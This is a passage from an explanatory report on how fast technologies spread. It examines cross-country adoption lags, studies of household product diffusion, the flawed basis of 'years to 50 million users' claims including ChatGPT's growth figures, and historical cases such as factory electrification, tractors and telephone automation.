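Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003, and they used only series with more than ten annual observations, so a series had to begin by 1993. They date personal computers and mobile phones to 1973 and the internet to 1983, which limited the lags they could observe to 20 years and 10 years respectively. In Fink and colleagues' results, 99% of the estimated lags are no longer than 19 years for personal computers and mobile phones, and 10 years for the internet. The match suggests that a similar cut-off removed late arrivals from their estimates too. For 4G, launched in 2009 and observed until 2023, no lag could exceed 14 years.

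A related problem affects usage lags, the number of years by which countries trail American levels of use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, found that many developing countries were fewer years behind in computers and mobile phones than in electricity or cars. They warned that this could be "merely the result of right censoring". If a country has fewer computers per head than the earliest American figure, researchers know only that its lag is longer than the period covered by the American data.

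The choice of technologies may add to the bias. Fink and colleagues started from technologies that were already in wide use in both rich and poor countries. An invention from 1980 that needs 60 years to reach poor countries could not yet meet that condition, while one from 1880 could. The recent end of such a list will tend to contain only fast technologies. Solar power, wind power and electric cars, which Fink and colleagues added deliberately, are all slower than the trend predicts:

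| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Lag predicted by the trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 111 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 42 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 38 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

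The exceptions depend partly on the choice of invention date. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from a model that went on sale in 2000 would cut the average lag from 37 years to 10 and make electric cars a fast technology. The contrast between energy and digital technologies is probably exaggerated too, because solar power's lag is measured from the laboratory stage and 4G's only from its commercial launch.

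Estimated arrival dates may also be unreliable when the data series is short. The estimated dates for electric cars average 2010, the first year of the data. For 2G, 3G and 4G, the average arrival date is within a year of the start of the data. These dates may be right, but a curve fitted to a short series can easily place the arrival near the first observation because there is no earlier evidence.

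Many estimates are also unusable. Fink and colleagues discarded those that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. This left 57% of their estimates, compared with about 65% in the two earlier studies. They kept 63 of 64 estimates for personal computers, but only 49 of 139 for telephones and 23 of 110 for 2G. Comin and Hobijn traced such failures to noisy data, records that begin long after a technology arrived, and upheavals such as civil wars, which distort the curve. The test removes errors that make a lag impossibly short but keeps many that make it too long, which could inflate the average lags for technologies with poor data, including some of the oldest.

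Comin and Mestieri checked whether their results depended on the form of the curve. They let its curvature vary by country, let demand respond more strongly to income, and left out the years in which a technology was becoming obsolete. Adoption lags still converged across countries, and intensity of use still diverged. These checks do not correct for the late arrivals missing from the data.

The older technologies provide better evidence that the acceleration is real. The average lag fell from 119 years for steamships to about 75 for railways, 39 for cars and 28 for passenger aviation, which dates from 1903. All of these have had a century or more to spread. Fink and colleagues have data on cars for 121 of their 139 countries, so few late adopters can be missing, although only half of those estimates pass the quality test. Lags therefore probably shortened substantially between the early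 19th century and the early 20th. It is much less certain that they have kept shortening at the same rate since about 1970.

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, which draws on Fink and colleagues' study, describes a "striking acceleration" from the telegraph and the car, which took four decades to reach countries, to ChatGPT, which took days. This compares arrival dates inferred from national totals with first visits to a website, which people could reach through networks and devices they already had. WIPO acknowledges that technologies still face long delays when they need new infrastructure, such as charging stations for electric cars.

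### Has the gap in use begun to close?

Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies with 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. This seems to understate the gap, because the average covers all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for advanced economies, whose average is 100% by definition. Without those, the average for developing economies is about 43%, close to the 44% in one of the study's regressions.

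Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity of use in developing economies relative to advanced ones was 0.29% lower for each later year of invention. Comin and Mestieri found a similar but stronger divergence. The pattern reversed for mobile networks, with intensity in developing economies at 110% of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Fink and colleagues see this as evidence of leapfrogging, in which countries with few fixed telephone lines went straight to mobile networks.

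But these figures measure network coverage, which includes people who own no phone. Coverage also cannot exceed 100% of the population, so countries become more alike as they approach that limit. In the same study, the average intensity is only 43% for mobile phones and 44% for internet use. Poorer countries may have caught up in network coverage while remaining well behind in use of the networks.

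The upward trend since 1990 is also fragile. It is based on three technologies, whose figures fall before they rise. Fink and colleagues estimate the increase at 1.2% for each later year of invention in one regression and 0.45% in another.

Wind power is better evidence of convergence because its data measure the electricity countries generate. Average intensity is 99% of the advanced level for wind and 81% for solar. However, only 32 countries have usable estimates for wind and 35 for solar, so we can't infer much from these figures about the many countries that generate almost none.

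In *Technology and Development*, Kenny and Yang (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion by measuring most technologies per person instead of relative to GDP. They updated CHAT and separated technologies that directly benefit consumers, such as vaccines and washing machines, from those that businesses use to make goods and services. Countries had converged strongly in the first group, but more slowly and only partly in the second. This fits their observation that quality of life has converged more than income.

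Kenny and Yang's result is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's, because Kenny and Yang follow the use of technologies over time, whereas Comin and Mestieri compare older inventions with newer ones. Suppose that rich countries once had 50 times as many telephones per head as poor ones and now have 3 times as many, while for computers the ratio has fallen from 100 to 6. Poor countries have caught up considerably in both technologies, yet the remaining gap is twice as large for computers. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' use of a typical technology converged over time, at an average of 4% a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

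## Do new products spread faster within a country than they used to?

A technology's adoption lag ends when it arrives in a country, so it doesn't measure how fast the technology then spreads among households. Marketing researchers have studied that spread mainly with appliances and electronics. In the United States, such products approached their maximum level of adoption about twice as fast around 1980 as in the 1940s. Rising incomes and a changing mix of products can explain this without any change in people's willingness to try new things. Much of the far larger acceleration in popular charts of "years to 50 million users" comes from inconsistent start dates and ways of counting users.

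### Thirty-one American products

Christophe Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* covers 31 electrical household durables between 1923 and 1996, including radios, televisions, video recorders and mobile phones. He fitted a single logistic model to all of them, estimating ceilings and slopes together. At the average slope of about 0.48, a product took about nine years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The slope rose by about 0.09 every ten years.

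A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to make that climb. One that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. The slope therefore doubled in 34 years, from about 0.32 to 0.64. The yearly growth rate r that produces such a doubling satisfies

(1 + r)^34 = 2

so r is about 0.021, or roughly 2% a year. At that rate, a product that arrives ten years after another makes the same climb in about 18% less time.

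These figures leave out the years before a product reaches 5% of households, a stage that was short for mobile phones and long for fax machines. Once past 5%, products that needed expensive infrastructure, such as radio and television, spread faster than others. Personal computers and video recorders, which came in competing standards early on, also spread faster. Perhaps many buyers had been waiting for more stations or for one standard to win, and then bought at about the same time.

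Recent products can also seem to spread faster than they do. Researchers have to estimate their ceilings from short records, and a ceiling set too low makes the slope too steep, as with Griliches's curve for Alabama. Estimating all the products together should limit such errors, but mobile phones, for example, were still far from their ceiling in 1996.

### Did people become readier to buy?

Van den Bulte traced almost all the differences in speed to purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change, and the kind of product. Once he controlled for these, no trend over time remained. He concluded that there was no need to assume, as some earlier researchers had, that tastes or values had changed.

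On this account, American households adopted new products sooner in 1980 than in 1946 largely because more of them could afford to. A threshold model would predict this, since rising incomes make a product worth its price to more households each year. The acceleration should therefore weaken if incomes stop growing.

Part of the acceleration came from changes in the mix of products. Products with competing standards spread unusually fast after the 5% mark, and they appeared only late in the period. Their arrival would have raised the average slope even if other kinds of products had spread no faster than before.

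The result doesn't prove that attitudes stayed the same. If incomes and openness to new products both rose steadily after the war, the estimated effect of income could include the effect of openness. Unemployment is more informative because it rises and falls, but it can't separate the effects of two steady trends. The evidence does show that faster adoption alone doesn't mean people have become keener on new products.

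### Weaker trends in other American data

Acceleration is less consistent in other data on American products. Estimates for a large set of home appliances show no statistical relationship between how fast a product spread and when it was introduced. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) also cites research by Barry Bayus in which the time from launch to peak sales did not appear to have fallen.

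Their own data cover 32 products launched between 1908 and 1983. The wait between a product's last patent before launch and its first substantial sales averaged 8.3 years, ranging from zero for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher. The wait was no shorter for later products.

Among products whose sales had peaked, those launched later reached their peak sooner, with a correlation of −0.61 between launch year and time to peak. Excluding products that had not yet peaked makes recent products look faster, because it leaves out the slow ones. Of the nine products launched since 1971, five had peaked, after about nine years on average. The video recorder and the personal computer, both launched in 1975, still had not peaked in 1992.

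Bayus (1998) used desktop computers introduced between 1974 and 1992 to test a related belief, that products stay on the market for less time than they used to. He found that neither the underlying technologies nor the individual models had become shorter-lived. In INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), he suggests that the belief persists partly because people define "product" differently. Someone who counts each new model as a product will see much faster turnover than someone who counts only new kinds of computer.

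Another test is to compare successive generations of the same technology, which keeps the kind of product roughly constant. One dataset covers 39 generations in 12 markets, including televisions, game consoles and steelmaking. Generations launched before 1940 took an average of 17 years to reach takeoff, the point at which slow early sales turn into rapid growth. The average fell to 3.7 years for those launched between 1940 and 1980, and to 1.6 years for later ones. Launch date mattered, but after accounting for it, whether a product belonged to a first or a third generation made no significant difference.

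Newer generations seem to spend less time at low sales, but after takeoff they grow at much the same pace as older ones. The parameters of the Bass model, which describe how readily people buy on their own and in response to earlier buyers, rose significantly between generations in only one of the markets, steelmaking.

This is compatible with Van den Bulte's result if much of the acceleration he found came from comparing different kinds of product, such as refrigerators and personal computers. The test is not strong, though, because some generations have only a few years of data and modest changes in the parameters would be hard to detect.

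Falling prices may explain why newer products take off sooner. The DVD player cost about $500 when it went on sale in 1997 and half that by 1999. The video recorder cost more in 1976 than in 1972, and sales took off in 1977 after the price fell. Manufacturers of DVD players had years of experience with video recorders, which probably helped them cut costs quickly.

### Fifteen products in 86 countries

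*Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016) looks for acceleration outside the United States. It covers 15 consumer durables in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010, for a total of 848 adoption curves. For each curve, it measures how long adoption took to rise from 1% of households to 10%, and from 1% to 50%.

The researchers started measuring at 1%, so they did not need launch dates, which are unreliable even for rich countries. Three earlier studies had used three different launch dates for the American microwave oven, up to 11 years apart. Because the end points were fixed, the researchers also did not have to estimate ceilings.

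Many products had not reached these marks by 2010. In India, for example, no product in the data went from 1% to 50%. An average of the times products took to reach a mark would leave out those that had not reached it, so Sood and Van den Bulte calculated a yearly rate instead. If 100 products are still below 10% at the start of a year and 12 of them reach it during the year, the rate is 12%. Products that stay below 10% lower the rate in every year they are in the data.

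The rate rose over the period in both rich and poor countries, especially after 2000, and more clearly for the 50% mark than for the 10% mark. The gap in speed between rich and poor countries widened for the 50% mark but stayed about the same for the 10% mark. This may be because the richest tenth of households in a poorer country shop much like people in rich countries, while the median household cannot afford to. The "poor" countries here are middle-income, because the data include none of the very poorest.

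The yearly rate can rise even if newer products spread no faster, because the products in the data are getting older. On an S-shaped curve, a product that has been on sale for several years is more likely to cross the next mark than one that has just arrived. When Sood and Van den Bulte allowed for this in their simplest models, the evidence of faster progress to 10% disappeared, though most of the evidence for 50% remained. When they modelled the years after 2000 separately, they found acceleration to both marks in that decade. But when they grouped products by the year each reached 1%, their graphs showed no convincing acceleration to 10% and only weak signs of it to 50%.

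Income growth explains little of the acceleration after 2000, and less than it did for the 31 American products. Sood and Van den Bulte's models do not include prices, so cheaper electronics could be responsible instead. Income growth also had little effect on the spread of kitchen and laundry appliances, which may be one reason data on home appliances alone show no acceleration.

### Where "50 million users" comes from

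The best-known figures on acceleration have a much weaker basis. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Department of Commerce report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, states that radio existed for 38 years before it had 50 million listeners. By its count, television took 13 years to reach that many people, the personal computer 16, and the internet four after it opened to the general public.

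Hannemyr (2003), in *The Internet as Hyperbole*, traced the radio and television figures to a 1997 graph by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which cited only its own research. The graph implies that in 1960 just 28% of Americans used radio and 25% used television, which contradicts every other source Hannemyr found.

The Commerce Department counted internet users worldwide, starting from 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easy to use, but its radio and television figures covered only the United States. The difference in coverage probably mattered less than the start date. The same report put American internet users alone at up to 62 million by 1997, but the internet already had several million users in 1993, whereas radio and television started from almost none.

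The figures changed as people repeated them. A report for the European Commission copied them within months. In 1999 a supplement to the *Observer* newspaper gave 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over three for the web. Two academics then presented those numbers as worldwide totals. A financial newsletter, citing Goldman Sachs, gave the original 38, 13 and four years as figures for Asia.

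Hannemyr counted American users again from census data and industry statistics, starting from the year each technology became available in roughly its lasting form. The table compares the results with figures from the Commerce Department and from a later Visual Capitalist chart, which the World Economic Forum reproduced in *In the race to 50 million users there's one clear winner* (2018).

| Years to 50 million users | Margherio and colleagues | Visual Capitalist | Hannemyr |
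|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | not given | 50 | about 43 |
| Radio | 38 | not given | under 10 |
| Television | 13 | 22 | under 10 |
| Internet | 4 | 7 | under 10 |

On Hannemyr's count, the telephone was slow, but radio, television and the internet all reached 50 million within a decade.

Hannemyr's start dates are open to dispute too. Radio's is 1920, when regular public broadcasting began in the United States, and the internet's is 1989, when companies began selling access to the public. By interpolation, radio reached 50 million Americans in about 1929 and the internet did so in about 1997, so they took nine and eight years. They took 35 and 33 years if we count instead from the first demonstration of wireless telegraphy in 1894 and from the invention of packet switching, the internet's basic method of sending data, in 1964. The two technologies took similar times with either pair of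 dates. The internet appears several times faster only if we count radio from its invention and the internet from its public release.

Adjusting for population growth makes the internet's spread look even slower compared with that of radio and television. Fifty million people were about 41% of Americans in 1930 but about 18% in the late 1990s. Ten years after their start dates, radio had reached about 46% of the population, television 48% and the internet 28%. The internet figure is probably too high, because Hannemyr counted everyone in a connected household as a user, and people were more likely to share the family radio than the family modem.

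### Years to a quarter of households

Another common comparison uses the time a product takes to reach a quarter of the population. *The Economy at Light Speed* (Cox and Alm, 1996), an essay in the annual report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put this at 55 years for the car, 35 for the telephone and 26 for television, but 16 for the personal computer and 13 for the mobile phone.

They described the first three figures as shares of the population but the one for computers as a share of households. If they counted cars per person, cars had to become much more common than computers to reach the same percentage. In a country with four people per household, there is one car for every four people only when there is one for every household.

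The start dates differ as well. Cox and Alm date the first working television to 1926, so their 26 years probably run from then until 1952. They count the computer from its market launch and appear to do the same for the mobile phone. Kohli and colleagues give both an invention year and a launch year for all three products, so all three can be counted from the same stage. The calculation below assumes that Cox and Alm counted computers from 1975 and mobile phones from 1983.

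| Product | Cox and Alm's figure | Years from invention | Years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 26 | 25 | 13 |
| Personal computer | 16 | 29 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 13 | 26 | 13 |

With consistent start dates, there is no acceleration from television to the mobile phone.

Cox and Alm's figures for the microwave oven and the video recorder show how much the measured speed of adoption depends on the start date. They date both inventions to the early 1950s and say that a quarter of American homes had both by 1986. That is more than 30 years, longer than they give for television. Yet they present the two products as examples of faster diffusion by counting only the 15 years since the microchip was introduced in 1971.

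### What user counts leave out

Another problem with charts that mix old machines with recent apps is that the online population has grown. According to Margherio and colleagues, about 100 million people used the internet at the end of 1997, so an online service could have reached 100 million users only by signing up all of them. By 2018, the World Economic Forum counted more than four billion internet users, so a service could reach 100 million by signing up fewer than one in forty.

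In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) divided the number of users of several popular apps by the number of people online at the time. The newer apps still tended to grow faster at the start, so growth in the online population does not fully explain the difference.

Cost also affects how fast a product spreads. In 1984 an American might have paid $3,500 for a mobile phone. Someone trying a free website today spends nothing extra, because they already own a phone or computer and pay for a connection. In a threshold model, such a product is worth trying for almost everyone on its first day. Its adoption time doesn't include the decades that computers, phones and networks took to spread.

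Many charts also count accounts or downloads as though they were regular users, but these totals don't fall when people stop using a product. If 10 million new people try an app each month and four fifths of them never return, the app has 100 million accounts after ten months. Only 28 million people use it in the tenth month, including 10 million newcomers and 18 million who stayed from earlier months. Owning a television is better evidence of continuing use than having an account, although some televisions also go unwatched.

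Finally, the charts include only successes, a bias that Rogers also saw in diffusion research. The bias grows when companies launch more products. If one app in 1,000 reaches 100 million users within three months, 100 launches a year will produce about one such app a decade, while 10,000 launches a year will produce about ten a year. A chart of record-breakers would then show a sharp acceleration even though the typical app spreads no faster than before.

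### ChatGPT's 100 million users

The claim that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months comes from an estimate by the investment bank UBS, which the news agency Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). UBS estimated that ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

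UBS did not have OpenAI's own figures, so it used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* reports that the bank's note gave an estimated 123 million unique visitors a month, up 116% on the month before. That implies about 57 million in December, which matches the figure in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

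The foreword to WIPO's 2026 report puts ChatGPT's time to reach 100 million users at "just a month", but UBS estimates that it had little more than half that many users after a month.

Unique visitors also differ from regular users, because the count can include people who opened the site once out of curiosity and may count someone with a phone and a laptop twice. Willison (2023) pointed to a press report with much lower figures. It cited two people with knowledge of the figures, who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its launch. Willison thought this more reliable than Similarweb's estimate, which relies partly on data from browser extensions.

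The daily figures are even harder to reconcile than the totals. Similarweb estimated 13 million unique visitors a day in January, but the insiders' figure for daily visits is less than half that, even though each visitor makes at least one visit. The two sources may have counted different things. For example, one may have counted everyone who loaded the page, and the other only those who used the chatbot.

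It is also unclear whether ChatGPT set a record. UBS analysts wrote only that they could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million monthly users. But downloads normally exceed monthly users. Pokémon GO also had months of publicity before its release, while Korzekwa found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before it launched.

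Even by the lower estimate, ChatGPT's early growth was exceptionally fast. Instagram took almost a year to reach 10 million users, and ChatGPT had three times as many in two months. But if the world had four billion internet users, even 123 million visitors were only about 3% of them. Van den Bulte began measuring how fast household products spread only once they had passed 5% adoption.

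## Why have some important technologies spread slowly?

Hybrid seed took over Iowa's corn land in about five years, but many technologies have spread more slowly. Electric motors reached American factories in about 1883 but did not supply half of factory power until about 1919. AT&T introduced automatic telephone switching in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level of use. It notes that economists often take such delays as a sign of some barrier to adoption.

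The motor, the tractor and the automatic exchange seem to have spread slowly for different reasons. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the most from motors. Early tractors were often not worth buying while farm labour was cheap. AT&T could not automate its switchboards without changing almost everything that depended on them.

### From line shafts to electric motors

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were running, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

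Many early users of electricity replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run while the others stood idle. "Unit drive" put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. A few manufacturers used unit drive before 1900, but group drive still had defenders in 1926.

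Saving energy was a weak reason to convert. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs. Unit drive gave manufacturers much more freedom to redesign the factory. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. Some reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from firms that had chosen to convert, so they may overstate what a typical factory would have gained.

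Most owners already had a working factory, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric power before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing such plants. If an old factory makes a product for $90 in running costs, and a new electric one would need $75 in running costs plus $20 for the building and machines, the owner is better off keeping the old factory, because $90 is less than $95. A new manufacturer would have to pay for a building either way, and so is better off choosing the electric one. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power stations began to replace factories' own generators.

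In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David replied in 1990 that electric power had also taken decades to show up in those statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) links the eventual surge in productivity to unit drive. The table shows the timing, using productivity figures and most of the motor shares from Devine, and the 1919 motor share from David and Wright.

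| Decade | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 to 1909 | Under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909 to 1919 | 25% to just over 50% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919 to 1929 | Just over 50% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

The share of power from electric motors rose by 20 to 30 percentage points in each decade, but productivity jumped only in the last, the 1920s. The growing share therefore can't explain the timing of the jump. Either factories began using motors differently then, as David argues, or something else changed.

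David and Wright accept that the labour market also changed. The United States cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50% to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but higher wages affected all of them, just as electricity did.

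### Did the gains really take so long?

Later research challenges the idea that factories waited decades for the benefits of electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared American manufacturing industries between 1890 and 1940 by how much energy they had used before electrification and how close their counties were to early hydroelectric plants. It found that electricity raised output per worker quickly and that the gains lasted.

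These results undermine the claim that early adopters gained little, but they are compatible with a long delay before the gains appeared in national figures. Many factories electrified late, and Fiszbein and colleagues found that electrification soon led to more capital per worker. Extra capital can raise output per worker without raising output relative to labour and capital combined, and David and Wright use the second measure for the surge of the 1920s.

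The American surge may also have been unusual. Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use in factories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, and found no general productivity bonus from it. This makes American conditions in the 1920s, such as high wages and heavy investment in new plants, a more important part of the explanation.

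### Tractors, horses and wages

American farmers had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and only about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, slowly at first and much faster after 1940. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so farmers seemed to have ignored a good machine for 20 years. Sally Clarke applied a threshold model, similar to David's for the reaper, to the Corn Belt and estimated that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one.

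Manuelli and Seshadri argue that the farmers were right to wait. Tractors improved while their price stayed roughly level, and an index of their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so they remained competitive while wages were low. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

Wages alone could change the choice between horses and a tractor. Suppose a job takes 100 hours of labour and $40 in other costs with horses, but 40 hours and $70 with a tractor. The tractor is cheaper only if wages are above 50 cents an hour.

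| Hourly wage | Cost with horses | Cost with a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $60 | $78 |
| $0.40 | $80 | $86 |
| $0.80 | $120 | $102 |

The farmer should switch to a tractor when the wage reaches $0.80, although the tractor's price has not changed. A better tractor could also justify switching. If it halved the $70 cost, the tractor would be cheaper even at the lowest wage, costing $43 compared with $60 for the alternative.

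To test their explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of farming with no barriers to adoption, in which farmers can rent any machine and each year choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour. Given the actual wages, prices and tractor quality, the model closely reproduced the S-shaped rise in the number of tractors. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed instead, it predicted far too few in every decade. Manuelli and Seshadri call wages the more important cause, but these simulations suggest that quality mattered at least as much.

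The model fits closely partly because some of its parameters were chosen to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. The real test is how well it matches the years in between. After 1940, horses disappear faster in the model than they did in reality, which may mean that some farmers were slow to switch after all. The model shows that barriers are not necessary to explain the national total, but individual farmers could still have lacked credit or information. It also takes the improvement of tractors as given, without explaining why that improvement took so long.

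Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, describes more specifically what improved. Early tractors could do only a few farm jobs. They spread rapidly where those jobs mattered, but were adopted more widely only after designs became more versatile. A farmer who still needed horses for the remaining work would have had to feed them anyway, so an early tractor saved less than its performance in the field suggested.

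### Automating the telephone exchange

In early telephone networks, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. He offered it to the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T later headed, but according to the Richmond Fed, Bell did not reply. Its managers valued the flexibility of human operators and did not want to make customers dial their own calls.

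*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies why AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, stayed in use until 1978.

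Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. An exchange without operators needed other ways to do this work, as well as new equipment, telephones and directories. In large cities, callers had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but they could not dial a name. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

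Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might reject automation in one task but accept it everywhere. Each activity, such as billing, involves its own task and a shared one, here call switching. Automating either task saves α/2. The firm also saves β if both tasks use the same method, manual or automatic. Before the cost of the machines, an activity then costs:

- 1 − β if both tasks are manual
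- 1 − α/2 if only switching is automatic
- 1 − α − β if both are automatic

With α at 0.2 and β at 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating switching alone makes the activity more expensive, while automating both tasks cuts its cost by almost a quarter. But automating both requires the firm to buy machines for every activity, so it may still prefer to wait until the machines improve.

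Census records support the claim that the rest of the business had to change. In cities of up to 100,000 people, telephone companies employed nearly 50% fewer operators after automation, but more clerks and mechanics. But the records can't show how much of the delay before 1919 came from reorganisation. Trials in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment saved little and gave no better service, so AT&T, like the farmers, was partly waiting for better equipment.

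After 1919 the size of the market mattered most. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000, while a city with 45,000 has over a billion. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately difficult in large cities. By 1940, at least some automatic switching was in use in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

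Small towns had a different reason to want automation, because many could not afford an operator at night. Some independent companies installed Strowger's system there long before AT&T automated its cities. This suggests that the late conversion of small exchanges also reflected AT&T's priorities. Britain and Australia were just as slow as AT&T, with conversion lasting from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries and also faced little competition, so the comparison does not rule out AT&T's regulated monopoly as a cause of its delay.

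### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding a business around a technology takes time and money. Companies buy machines, which national accounts record as investment, but they also redesign jobs, retrain staff and try out new routines, and much of that spending is not recorded as investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that this omission makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve.

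Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's routines for a new machine. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured output per worker drops by 10%. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, which statisticians would count as output if they could measure it. After the redesign, the ten return to their old jobs and output rises to 115 units a year.

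Measured productivity is now too high rather than too low. The firm put 20 worker-years, worth 20 units of goods, into the redesign. At a normal return of 10% a year, that investment would account for 2 of the 15 extra units. Because the accounts never recorded it as capital, they attribute all 15 to higher productivity. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

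David had described similar effects. He added that firms in a long transition spend some of their money on experiments that never pay off, and that statistics often miss improvements in quality, so some benefits never appear in the figures.

The electrification of factories is weaker evidence for an early dip in productivity than it may seem. By Devine's figures, growth in output per hour had already slowed from 27% in the 1880s to 15% in the 1890s, when motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power. Spending on electrification can hardly have caused that slowdown. Researchers also can't tell from a dip alone whether a technology is valuable, because valuable and useless technologies both absorb resources at first. They need direct evidence of what firms spent on reorganising and what they gained from it.

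### What has to change along with the technology

These cases suggest that a technology may spread more slowly when users must rebuild their equipment and routines around it. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid corn required no dramatic changes in farming, and that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly without significant changes in medical practice. Barcode scanners could speed up a shop's checkout, but to get their full benefit the shop also needed stock-control software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packaging.

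Some uses of a technology can spread more slowly than others because they require more changes. A factory could use an electric motor to turn its old line shaft with few other changes, but unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, worked best in a new factory. The need to reorganise may therefore delay the gains from a technology much more than it delays first use. Counts of adopters, whether of electricity or of generative AI, do not distinguish between these kinds of use.

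A technology that fits existing routines can still spread slowly if it isn't yet worth its price. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, farmers face no cost of reorganising but still take decades to switch to tractors. A subsidy or a rise in wages could speed up adoption in such a case, but it would do less for a firm like AT&T before 1919, which still had to work out how to run a telephone service without an operator on every call.

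## Have people taken up generative AI faster than the PC and the internet?

Counted from launch, generative AI has spread faster than the PC or the internet. By February 2026, a little over three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 58% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. At the same point after their launches, about 20% of that age group used personal computers and roughly 30% of the population used the internet. Generative AI's lead over the PC is much smaller at work than at home, and might vanish if only daily users were counted. It gained almost all of its lead over the internet in its first two years.

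Most of the evidence comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They modelled their survey on questions the US government asked about computers in 1984.

### A survey built for comparison

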